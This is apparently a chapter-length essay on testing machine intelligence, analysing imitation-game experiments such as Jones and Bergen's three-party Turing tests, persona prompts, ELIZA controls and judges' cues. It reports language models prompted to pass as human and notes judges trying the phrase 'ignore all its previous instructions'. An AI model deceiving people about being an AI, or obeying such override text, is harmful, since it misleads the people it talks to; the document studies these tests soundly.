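The most serious objection is that the comment treats people and machines alike when we know different things about them. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, compares judging intelligence to judging fruit in a shop. We can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if we knew that many people were making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers from an unassisted person are strong evidence of intelligence because we know how people work. Suppose 80% of intelligent people and 80% of intelligent machines would pass an examination.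 If only 1% of people without the relevant ability would pass, the likelihood ratio for a person is 0.8 / 0.01 = 80. If 30% of machines without intelligence would pass, because their training text contains so many similar questions, the ratio for a machine is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. These figures are invented, but they show why asking for more evidence from a machine need not be prejudice.

Maudlin's argument shows that the inference from behaviour to intelligence is weaker for present-day computers, although he concludes that it fails. How much weaker it is depends on the behaviour. A large store of old examination papers helps a great deal with another examination, but much less with a new game or an unsolved problem.

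Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further. He says that language models are known to work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this already explains their behaviour sufficiently. Establishing machine intelligence would then require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. But no machine could meet that requirement, since everything a machine does can be explained by its mechanism. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing what it has to compute to predict well. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

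Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a better argument from mechanism, because theirs leads to a test. They cite a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody would conclude that they could reason flexibly about people. Two systems that give the same answers by different processes may behave differently when conditions change, and a tester can change the conditions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current models remain brittle when this happens, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend heavily on people to set and correct their tasks. The results of GPT-6 Astra, which came out months after the *Nature* comment, weaken the claim about unfamiliar conditions, at least for small games with fixed rules, but they do not show that models are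 reliable outside such games.

Chen and colleagues make a good case that the leading models have broad, human-level abilities. The case for general intelligence is weaker if that includes efficient learning or reliable performance in changing conditions, and the comment's examples, conversation and examinations, are not the best evidence of those abilities.

### Ranking the behaviours

The ranking below starts with the behaviour that is hardest to produce by a shortcut, assuming the tester takes the precaution in the third column. The order of the top two is debatable. Many people have already looked for an easy way to solve a famous open problem and failed, whereas developers can prepare a system for new puzzles by training it on similar ones. But the puzzles cover several abilities, while a proof may show ability in only one field.

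| Behaviour, hardest to fake first | Cheap process that could produce it | Precaution | Systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a result nobody had | Large-scale search, many unreported failures, or ideas from people | Choose a problem that experts have tried hard to solve, and count all attempts and human help | Some Erdős problems solved; OpenAI claims a long-standing conjecture as well |
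| Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience | Trying everything, or practice on similar tasks | Use unpublished tasks and count actions | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
| Replacing a habitual response | Having no such habit, or training on trick questions | Confirm the habit first, then use a new alteration | Mixed: older models often failed to adjust, while Astra revised its methods in games |
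| Carrying a long task through obstacles | A fixed script, endless retries, human help or cheating | Add unforeseen obstacles and report cheating separately | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring |
| Open-ended conversation | Stock phrases and changes of subject | Make each question depend on earlier answers | The leading models converse well on almost any subject |

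## How to run an imitation test and read its result

The design of an imitation test can greatly change its result. In one two-party test, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had instructions to play a particular character, and judges took it for human 77% of the time. In a three-party test by some of the same researchers, it had no character to play, and judges took it for human only 21% of the time. We can't learn much about GPT-4o from either figure without knowing how the experimenters got it.

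The lower figure is one result from a much larger experiment, probably the most careful imitation test of language models so far. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side and sent the first message in each. Messages could have up to 300 characters, and the machines' replies arrived after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages. After five minutes, or sooner if she had decided, the judge said which witness was human, how confident she was and why. The 284 participants produced 1,023 usable games.

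### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the judge can compare the witness only with her own idea of how people write, while in a three-party test she can also see how a real person answers.

The judge also knows that exactly one of the witnesses is a machine. In a two-party test she may have to guess how common machines are, and if she guesses too low she may call nearly everyone human. Language models made this mistake when researchers at Université Paris Cité used them as judges. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, seven models from around the middle of 2025 could ask each hidden witness up to ten questions. They answered "human" in more than nine tests out of ten. They correctly identified 123 of 140 humans, but caught only 3 of the 49 machines with minimal instructions to pass for human and none of those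 with a detailed persona.

A two-party result therefore means little unless we also know how often judges call real people human. If judges call a machine human 60% of the time but call people human 80% of the time, they can tell the two apart. In a three-party test, the win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Jones and Bergen conclude that a win rate of 50% shows that judges cannot distinguish the machine from a human, whereas a good two-party result shows only that people might easily mistake it for one. The three-party test has also been harder to pass in practice. In earlier tests of this kind, judges picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

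The two-party test is closer to ordinary life, though, because a stranger who writes to you online does not come with a human for comparison. The two-party test may be the better choice for measuring how easily a chatbot could deceive people, while the three-party test is better for finding out whether people can tell a chatbot from a human at all.

### How long the conversation lasts

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, the typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge sent each witness about four. That is enough for some small talk and perhaps one difficult question, but not for an examination like Turing's about the sonnet.

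To find out whether more time would help the judges, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and a 15-minute limit. This time nobody could finish early, and the typical conversation had 22 messages.

Making every game the same length also makes the results easier to interpret. In the five-minute experiment, judges were less accurate in longer games against a weak chatbot, probably because they could end a game as soon as they spotted the program. The long games were therefore mostly those in which the judge was unsure, and the extra conversation itself is unlikely to have confused them.

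Even 15 minutes is short compared with a friendship or a fraud that lasts for weeks. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, in which a machine would have to avoid contradicting itself for much longer.

### Who judges

Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use on how well judges did.

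Having something in common with the human witness may matter more. The students were better judges than the Prolific workers, possibly because the human witnesses were fellow students, so the student judges could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The experimenters had told the machines about the psychology department's current courses, but they could not supply everything that students know about their university. Recruiting judges and witnesses from the same small community therefore makes the test harder for the machine than recruiting strangers.

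Real experts may have an advantage too. In the 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues asked 33 AI experts whether people or machines had written various texts. The experts recognised more of the machines' texts than other judges did, but were no better at recognising people's. The researchers also trained ordinary judges by telling them after each answer whether they were right. This helped slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

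Nobody in Jones and Bergen's experiment had practised with feedback, and the judges had no special reward for being right. Jones and Bergen recommend testing the effects of both practice and rewards. Until someone does, we can learn from their results how well people identify a machine on a first try with nothing at stake, but not how well people can do at their best.

### What the machine is told

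A language model needs some instructions, because otherwise it will probably say it is an AI as soon as the judge asks. Jones and Bergen used two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also described the game and supplied recent news. In the persona prompt, they added instructions to act like a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and liked using slang.

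Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. The best of many combinations usually owes part of its success to luck. If you toss 35 coins ten times each, one may well come up heads eight or nine times, but it is unlikely to do so again. They avoided this problem by testing the chosen combinations in new games with new judges.

Jones and Bergen think it is fair to coach the machine, since every program depends on instructions from people, and a developer could train the model to behave the same way without a prompt. But nobody coached the human witnesses, and Jones and Bergen admit that the witnesses might have done as well as the machine if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

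A persona can also make the test easier by giving the machine an excuse for bad answers. The judge will forgive a small child for knowing nothing about politics, and a foreigner for misunderstanding a question. An introvert has a milder excuse, since he can give short replies, which contain fewer clues, without seeming odd. A tester should report results with and without the persona, and should avoid personas that excuse failure at what she wants to test.

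### A weak program as a control

A win rate close to 50% may mean that the judges could not tell the machine from a human, or that they were just guessing, like Kabbach's imagined judges who know no English.

Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Attentive judges should usually recognise it as the machine. ELIZA won 23% of its games, far below 50%, so the judges as a group were not guessing.

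Some of them may have been, however, and ELIZA's result allows a rough estimate of how many. Suppose that attentive judges never pick ELIZA, and that the others guess. Guessers pick ELIZA half the time, so

ELIZA's win rate = ½ × share of games decided by guessing.

A win rate of 23% would mean that judges guessed in 46% of games. This is an upper limit, because some judges had reasons for picking ELIZA.

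Guessing pulls every result towards 50%. If judges guessed in 46% of games, and attentive judges picked a certain model only 30% of the time, its win rate would be

0.46 × 50% + 0.54 × 30% ≈ 39%.

Careless judges who guess can make a model look more human than it is. But guessing cannot lift a win rate above 50%, so if a model scores 70%, guessing has probably lowered its result.

A weak control such as ELIZA shows that judges could detect a crude program, but not that they could detect a subtle one. A more demanding experiment might also include a language model from a few years earlier, to see how small a difference the judges can notice.

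### A pass mark fixed in advance

Experimenters should choose the pass mark before they see any results, because it is easy to find a standard that a known result meets. Jones and Bergen publicly registered their hypotheses beforehand. A model would pass if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning any shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. They also set a stricter standard, a win rate significantly above 50%, which would mean the model had outperformed the human witnesses.

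The weaker standard is easier to pass in a small experiment. If a machine wins 8 games out of 20, its win rate is 40%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 61%. The result is therefore not significantly below 50%, and the machine passes. If it wins 400 games out of 1,000, the plausible range is 37% to 43%, and it fails. One remedy is to require the whole range to lie above some limit, such as 45%. The tester then needs enough games to narrow the range. For a win rate near 50%, about 384 games narrow it to 5 percentage points on either side.

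Fixing the pass mark in advance does not help if the mark is wrong. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing 33% of 30 judges. The organisers had taken their 30% pass mark from Turing's forecast rather than choosing it to suit the chatbot, but Turing did not offer the forecast as a standard. The mark was too low, because judges who are right two-thirds of the time can clearly tell people from machines.

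The sample was also too small to support the claim. With 10 successes out of 30, Goostman's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 50%, so the result does not show that it was above 30%.

Goostman's persona made the result weaker still. It claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine who spoke English as a second language, so judges could attribute many of its grammatical mistakes and gaps in knowledge to the boy's English and age instead of taking them as signs of a machine. At best, Goostman had shown that it could sometimes pass for a child with whom the judge could hardly hold a conversation. About a decade later, ELIZA won 27% of its games against Prolific workers without such a persona. Different people judged the two programs under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a very simple program could reach 33%.

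In its 2025 report *Umělá inteligence s falešnou osobností snadno prošla Turingovým testem lidskosti*, the Czech public television channel ČT24 still described Goostman as the first program to have beaten people convincingly.

### The results in San Diego

The table gives the number of games each machine won in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
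|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

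OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best result. With the persona prompt it won 74 + 111 = 185 of its 254 games. To see how far luck could have affected this figure, we can work out its standard error, the typical size of the error in an average of this many games:

win rate = 185 / 254 = 72.8%

standard error = √(0.728 × 0.272 / 254) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

95% interval = 72.8% ± 1.96 × 2.8 ≈ 67% to 78%.

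If someone repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval like this each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. The calculation assumes that the games are independent. That is roughly true here, because each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, although the same person could be the human witness in several games. The whole interval lies far above 50%, which means judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human, so it met the stricter standard as well as the weaker one.

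The result for LLaMa-3.1, a model made by Meta, is less clear. Its combined win rate was 56%, but the two groups of judges differed widely. Prolific workers picked it significantly more often than the human witness. Students picked it 45% of the time, with an interval of about 36% to 55%, so it passed with them only in the weak sense that they had not shown they could detect it.

Without the persona, both models did much worse. The students detected them reliably. With the Prolific workers, the models' win rates were below 50%, but not significantly so, and they passed by the weaker standard. These are the smallest samples of language-model games in the experiment apart from GPT-4o's, so the result may be due more to the small number of games than to the models' ability.

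The figures are easy to mix up. ČT24 reported that GPT-4.5 went from 36% without a persona to 76% with one, but the 36% is for both groups of judges and the 76% is for Prolific workers alone. The score rose from 36% to 73% across both groups, and from 42% to 76% among Prolific workers. ČT24 also wrongly said that GPT-4.5 without a persona did worse than ELIZA. It did better, and GPT-4o was the model that scored slightly below ELIZA.

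In the 15-minute experiment, OpenAI's newer model GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, or 59%, and LLaMa-3.1 won 84 of 151, or 56%, both with the persona prompt. ELIZA won 16 of 95, or 17%. Both language models passed again, but only GPT-5 met the stricter standard, and it did so narrowly.

The best win rate fell from 73% to 59%, but we can't conclude that the extra time caused the drop, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then and the model was different. LLaMa-3.1 allows a fairer comparison, since it had the same persona and faced Prolific workers in both experiments. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, but with so few games a drop of this size could easily be due to chance. Longer conversations may help judges a little, but they did not help enough to make either model detectable.

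### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen classified the judges' questions, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, such as asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested its knowledge of its surroundings, such as the weather or the screen layout, in 13%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing illustrated with chess and arithmetic.

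Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences such as being in love. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about love, so they can describe it well. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for making language models misbehave, such as telling the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may also have been more skilful in other ways, so we don't know whether these approaches would work as well for everyone.

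The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the choice of questions does not fully explain why the students did better, because they were more accurate with nearly every kind of question.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing (27%), such as a typing mistake, or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some had only a feeling that they could not explain. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the judge mentioned how directly the witness had answered questions, or that it didn't know something any AI should know, which suggested it was human.

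Some judges used similar reasoning to choose ELIZA. One found it sarcastic, and another said, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges knew modern chatbots and expected a machine to be polite and helpful, but ELIZA was neither. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into a simple program's output, therefore does not fully explain its 23%.

### What the win rate measures

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than real people do because judges can't observe humanness directly. Each judge has one idea of how people behave and another of how AI systems behave, and picks as human the witness that fits the first better or the second worse. A machine can fit the judge's idea of a person better than a particular person does, just as an actor with the right accent may seem more like a New Yorker than someone born there.

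On this reading, a win rate depends on both the machine and the judges. Rudeness would no longer help ELIZA if judges learned that chatbots can be rude, and the persona of the slang-using introvert might make judges suspicious if they had heard about it.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% raises the question of whether it really passed. The test is supposed to detect whether judges can distinguish a machine from a person, and a rate this high means that they did respond to a difference, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ from each other. If two humans competed as witnesses, one might win most of the games because of her personality or way of writing, and we would not say that she had failed to be human. This is a good answer to someone who claims that GPT-4.5 failed, but "indistinguishable"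 is still not quite the right word for its result, because judges chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person.

The win rate is also limited as evidence of intelligence. The persona prompt, a paragraph about slang, raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, but it did not make the model twice as intelligent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA even though only GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics, so a low win rate is very weak evidence about whether a machine is intelligent.

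A high win rate is more informative than a low one. Jones and Bergen argue that a model might fail for superficial reasons but could not succeed by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it competes with a real person, who doesn't need tricks. The persona's effect weakens this argument, since it shows how much writing style can contribute. But the model also had to understand the judge's messages, answer them sensibly and stay in character. ELIZA could not have followed the persona prompt. The results are good evidence that GPT-4.5 can converse, and Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures human-likeness rather than intelligence directly.

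### Reading a transcript or asking questions

In October 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version of Zhang and colleagues' study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. With 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges, it is much larger than Jones and Bergen's study, but most of its tests did not involve conversation. In those, judges had to say whether a human or a machine had written a caption for a photograph, associated one word with another, named the main colour in a picture, listed the objects in it or produced a series of gaze movements across it. In the preprint, conversation accounts for 504 of the judges and 11,265 of their answers.

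These judges did not talk to anyone. They read all or part of a finished conversation, up to 24 messages long, and said of each speaker whether it was human or a machine. They recognised human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. In other words, they took machines for human 53% of the time, which would look like a pass if we forgot that they took people for human more often. Zhang and colleagues average the two rates of correct answers to measure how detectable the machines were:

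(66% + 47%) / 2 ≈ 57%,

where 50% would mean that judges could not tell the difference at all.

Readers seem to have recognised machines better when they had a human for comparison. They recognised 56% of the machines that were talking to a person, but only 43% when both speakers were machines. Telling readers that half the answers came from humans made no significant difference, so the advantage of a three-party test may come more from the comparison than from knowing what share of the speakers are machines.

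BlenderBot, an older chatbot, fooled readers more often than any other machine. When it talked to another copy of itself, readers called the speakers human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for two real people. Yet a simple statistical program, trained to sort single sentences into human-written and machine-written ones, detected BlenderBot more easily than the other chatbots. Its sentences differed from people's in regular ways that readers did not notice. So a machine that people can't tell from a human may still be easy to detect by other means.

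Readers can't follow up an evasive answer or change the subject to something difficult. The conversations also gave them few clues, because nobody in them was trying to find out who was human. Participants were told to chat as if texting, on topics such as music, sport or films. Zhang and colleagues compare the reader to someone who comes across an exchange on social media and wonders whether the people in it are real.

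Zhang and colleagues built a mobile app for three-party tests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to see what happens when judges ask their own questions. The judges were right in all ten conversations, which averaged 2.5 exchanges each. In three of them the roles were reversed and the human pretended to be an AI, so a machine tried to pass for human in only seven. Seven correct verdicts out of seven are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 60%. Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, a report published on a Russian technology site, rightly warns against drawing far-reaching conclusions from so few conversations.

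GPT-3.5 was also recognisable for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its conversation. Its safety rules sometimes made it refuse a question and say that it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies did not quite match those of people typing on their phones. When the researchers used a different model, LLaMA-3-70B, with its safety rules disabled, 28 new participants no longer identified the model every time in 188 trials, though they were better at it in longer conversations.

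Letting judges ask questions does not ensure that they can detect a machine. Jones and Bergen's judges could ask whatever they liked, and they still took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they did the real human witnesses. Questions help only if the judge uses them well, and most of those judges made small talk. Zhang and colleagues' live test differed from the transcripts in several ways besides letting judges ask questions, including the model, the topics and the presence of a human for comparison. To isolate the effect of asking questions, an experimenter could let one group of judges question the witnesses and show the same conversations to a second group afterwards. If the questioners did better than the readers, the advantage would come from having chosen the questions.

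### Testing a system inside a working community

Some researchers want to stop using imitation as the standard. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a *Science* article that proposes evaluating AI without asking whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

In *How to Recognize Artificial Mathematical Intelligence in Theorem Proving*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar suggests one way to judge a machine by its behaviour without relying on imitation. He imagines an AI that proves theorems mathematicians find interesting and presents them in papers, as a human mathematician would. He proposes judging whether it is intelligent by how it interacts with the mathematical community. Correct proofs would not be enough, since a program that merely searched for them might produce them too.

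Suppose a referee finds a gap in one of the machine's proofs. An intelligent author could repair the gap, explain why it doesn't matter, or admit that the theorem is false. Other mathematicians might ask why the machine chose this problem, whether its method would work on another one, or what it thinks of a colleague's conjecture. Over months, they would find out whether its answers were useful to them.

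This kind of test avoids several weaknesses of a five-minute game. The judges are experts with a reason to ask difficult questions, because relying on a bad answer would waste their time. The machine doesn't have to hide its strengths or pretend to have had human experiences. A machine that relied on prepared remarks would soon run out of them.

But the test lacks the protections of a controlled experiment. The mathematicians know that their colleague is a machine, so some may dismiss its ideas unfairly and others may be too easily impressed. There is no control like ELIZA, no agreed pass mark and no obvious date on which to announce the result. The people who run the machine might also be secretly improving its answers. An organiser could reduce some of these problems by having the machine and some human mathematicians submit papers and answer referees under pseudonyms, and by recording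 any human help. The referees would then judge the mathematics without being told who wrote it, though they might still guess from the style.

A community test is also narrow. It can show that a machine is a good colleague in mathematics, but other communities would have to test it on other work, and no community's work covers everything that intelligent people do.

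## How a judge's expectations change the verdict

A judge can't learn anything from a message without some idea of how people and machines usually write. For example, some judges took ELIZA for human because it was rude. They reasoned sensibly from the belief that machines aren't rude, but that belief was false of ELIZA.

### Two judges and one slangy message

Suppose judges A and B read the same slangy message from a hidden witness, and both start with even odds that the witness is human. Judge A thinks that 60% of humans but only 10% of machines write like this. Her likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so her odds that the witness is human rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Judge B thinks that 60% of humans and 60% of machines write like this. His ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so he stays at 50%. Both judges calculate correctly, but they reach different verdicts because they expect machines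 to write differently.

Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how often people and machines really use slang. Suppose a persona prompt tells the machine to use slang, and it does so in 80% of games. The human witnesses are politer with strangers and use slang in only 40%. The correct ratio is then 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so slang should lower the probability that the witness is human to 33%.

Judge A would do badly in a series of three-party games against this machine. If she picks the slangy witness whenever there is only one, and otherwise guesses, her results are:

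- only the human is slangy: 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of games, and she is right;
- only the machine is slangy: 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of games, and she is wrong;
- both are slangy or neither is: 44% of games, and she is right in half of them, or 22%.

She is right in 8% + 22% = 30% of games, so the machine's win rate is 70%. Judge B, who learns nothing from slang and always guesses, is right in 50% of games. A false belief about machines can therefore make a judge less accurate than guessing would, and can produce a win rate far above 50%, like GPT-4.5's 73%.

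The same thing happens when someone judges whether a machine is intelligent, because the judge can also be wrong about what unintelligent machines can do.

### Crediting a machine with too much

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks back into questions. The program looked for key words and reused the patient's own phrases with the pronouns changed. If you typed that you were worried about your exams, it could ask why you were worried about your exams. De Santis and Rizzi (2025) report in *Noosemia* that many users still credited the program with understanding and empathy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his own secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, exchanged a few remarks with it and then asked him to leave the room.

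The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named the ELIZA effect in a 1995 book. ELIZA's users had a fairly good reason for mistakenly thinking that the program understood them. In their experience, only people who understood a remark could reply to it aptly, so they assumed that a machine without understanding would hardly ever do so. Weizenbaum had set out to show how little a program needed to give this impression. Gonçalves points out that Weizenbaum's 1962 article on the subject was titled "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent".

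The effect was still strong in 1991, at the first Loebner contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the contest, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people without special knowledge of computers. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans, then ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began. Each program or person had a single topic, and the rules forbade judges to use "trickery or guile".

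Five of the ten judges classified the winning program as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which Shieber considers a clever choice because it made the program's failures look like successes. Judges notice an irrelevant remark from a program that is supposed to discuss wine, but they take the same remark from a whimsical program as whimsy.

An earlier program, PARRY, had benefited in the same way from playing a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its conversations alongside those of real patients could not tell them apart better than chance, perhaps because real paranoid patients often answer evasively or change the subject. A strange reply is good evidence of a machine only if people rarely give strange replies, and the psychiatrists expected paranoid patients to give them. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, announcing a model of an autistic child that he said matched such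 a patient exactly because it never responded, and that would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### Taking a person for a machine

Cynthia Clay, one of the two human witnesses in Boston, talked about Shakespeare. Three judges decided that she was a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know more about Shakespeare than any human would. People later called mistaking a human for a computer the confederate effect, because the contest's organisers called the hidden humans confederates.

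The judge was right that very few people know so much about Shakespeare, but Clay had chosen her own topic, and people who choose to answer questions about Shakespeare usually know a lot about him. The judge had therefore expected too little of her. The judge had also expected too much of the programs in the contest, which mostly repeated the judges' words or reacted to key words and were much less likely to show expert knowledge.

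A judge who followed the instructions and classified Clay as a machine also had to classify at least one program as human, because the organisers had announced a minimum of two human witnesses and technical problems had left only two. A three-party test has the same effect, since a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects the person. GPT-4.5's win rate therefore does not show whether the machine was convincing or the human witnesses were unconvincing. A test that asks about each witness separately, as Zhang and colleagues' did, can distinguish mistaking a machine for a human from mistaking a human for a machine.

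### Crediting a machine with too little

In the AI effect, the opposite of the ELIZA effect, people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This can be reasonable if they have independent grounds for thinking that the machine's method takes no intelligence. Someone who thought that only an intelligent machine could play good chess might learn that a program does it by checking millions of positions. If she already had reason to think that checking positions takes no intelligence, she could reasonably conclude that chess is weaker evidence of intelligence than she had supposed. But arguing that a task can't take intelligence because a machine has done it assumes that the machine isn't intelligent, which is what the test was supposed to find out. On that reasoning, no performance could count in the machine's favour. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before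 machines mastered language, that learning and using a language takes no intelligence.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two more ways of underrating machines. They call both anthropocentric, meaning that people judge language models by human standards without good reason. Their argument depends on the difference between competence, the capacity to do something under ideal conditions, and performance, what happens in the test. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a student who panics may be competent and still perform badly. Psychologists who study people look out for both problems, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models mostly look out only for good performance without competence.

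One kind of anthropocentric bias is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else in the test may have caused it. For example, a researcher can test a model's sensitivity to grammar by asking it which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". But to answer correctly, the model must also be able to judge sentences. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often did better with this second method, although it tested the same knowledge of grammar.

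Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A defender of language models could abuse this argument by finding an excuse for every failure. In one dispute, models did well on analogy puzzles made from strings of letters but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models did badly without a tool. We can test this excuse by giving the models a tool that counts. If they still fail, the excuse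 was wrong. Even if they succeed, their trouble with counting matters when we are judging whether they can be trusted to solve such puzzles by themselves.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other kind of bias mechanistic chauvinism, which is denying that a machine is really competent because it does something differently from people, however well it does it. A language model that adds numbers by a method no human uses can still add, as long as the method works for new numbers. A model that has only memorised a huge list of sums can't add, because it would fail on any sum not on the list.

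Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to start from human abilities, because we need some idea of what to look for, but they deny that a machine must have those abilities in their human form. This seems right, although one might object that human thinking is the right standard for models, since humans are our only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. An unfamiliar method is still a good reason for more tests, because it may fail where a human method would not.

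### Finnish judges and colloquial Finnish

An experiment in Finland shows how a reasonable expectation can mislead judges. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran three-party tests in Finnish and predicted that judges would detect the machine. The prediction was reasonable because language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. Finns also use AI more than most Europeans. In earlier imitation games between people, even the children of Somali immigrants who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass for majority Finns.

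The researchers described the experiment to the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to suggest a persona prompt, and used the result. Under this prompt, the model had to play a Finn between 18 and 35, write short and sometimes incomplete sentences, use everyday expressions and forget things now and then. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human witness's.

Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each judging one game while acting as the human witness in another. In each round, the judge sent a question to both witnesses and saw both answers together. She then said which witness was human, how sure she was on a scale from 1 to 4, and why. Judges had to complete at least three rounds before giving a final verdict, and there was no time limit. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes and produced 178 assessments of single exchanges and 36 final verdicts.

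Segersven and Henttonen measured the judges' success with an identification ratio. They counted every answer with the lowest confidence as undecided and calculated:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

A ratio of 1 means that every judgement was correct, −1 means that every judgement was wrong, and 0 is chance. The judges were at chance by both measures:

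final verdicts: (17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 1 / 36 ≈ 0.03

single exchanges: (66 − 70) / (66 + 70 + 42) = −4 / 178 ≈ −0.02.

ChatGPT passed by the standard the researchers had registered beforehand, which was that the final ratio should not differ significantly from 0. But 36 verdicts are too few to show that people can't detect ChatGPT. The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.30 and 0.36, and if no answers were undecided, a ratio of 0.36 would mean that judges were right 68% of the time.

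The judges' reasons are more informative than the overall result. The researchers sorted the 178 assessments by the main kind of evidence the judge used.

| What the judge relied on | Assessments | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing mistakes | 58 | −0.35 |
| Selfhood, such as memories, feelings or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Technical probing of what language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
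| Situation, such as what the witness could see or feel | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right. Yet 30 of the 36 participants relied on it at least once, and half of them began with it. Selfhood was the most common basis for judgments overall and helped a little. Technical probing had the best ratio of right to wrong judgments, but it was used in only 24 assessments, so the advantage could be due to chance.

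Colloquial Finnish was the worst cue. Judges cited it as a sign of a human in 23 assessments and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, a ratio of −0.57. In one example, a judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to stress so much about other people's opinions. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored this difference and chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

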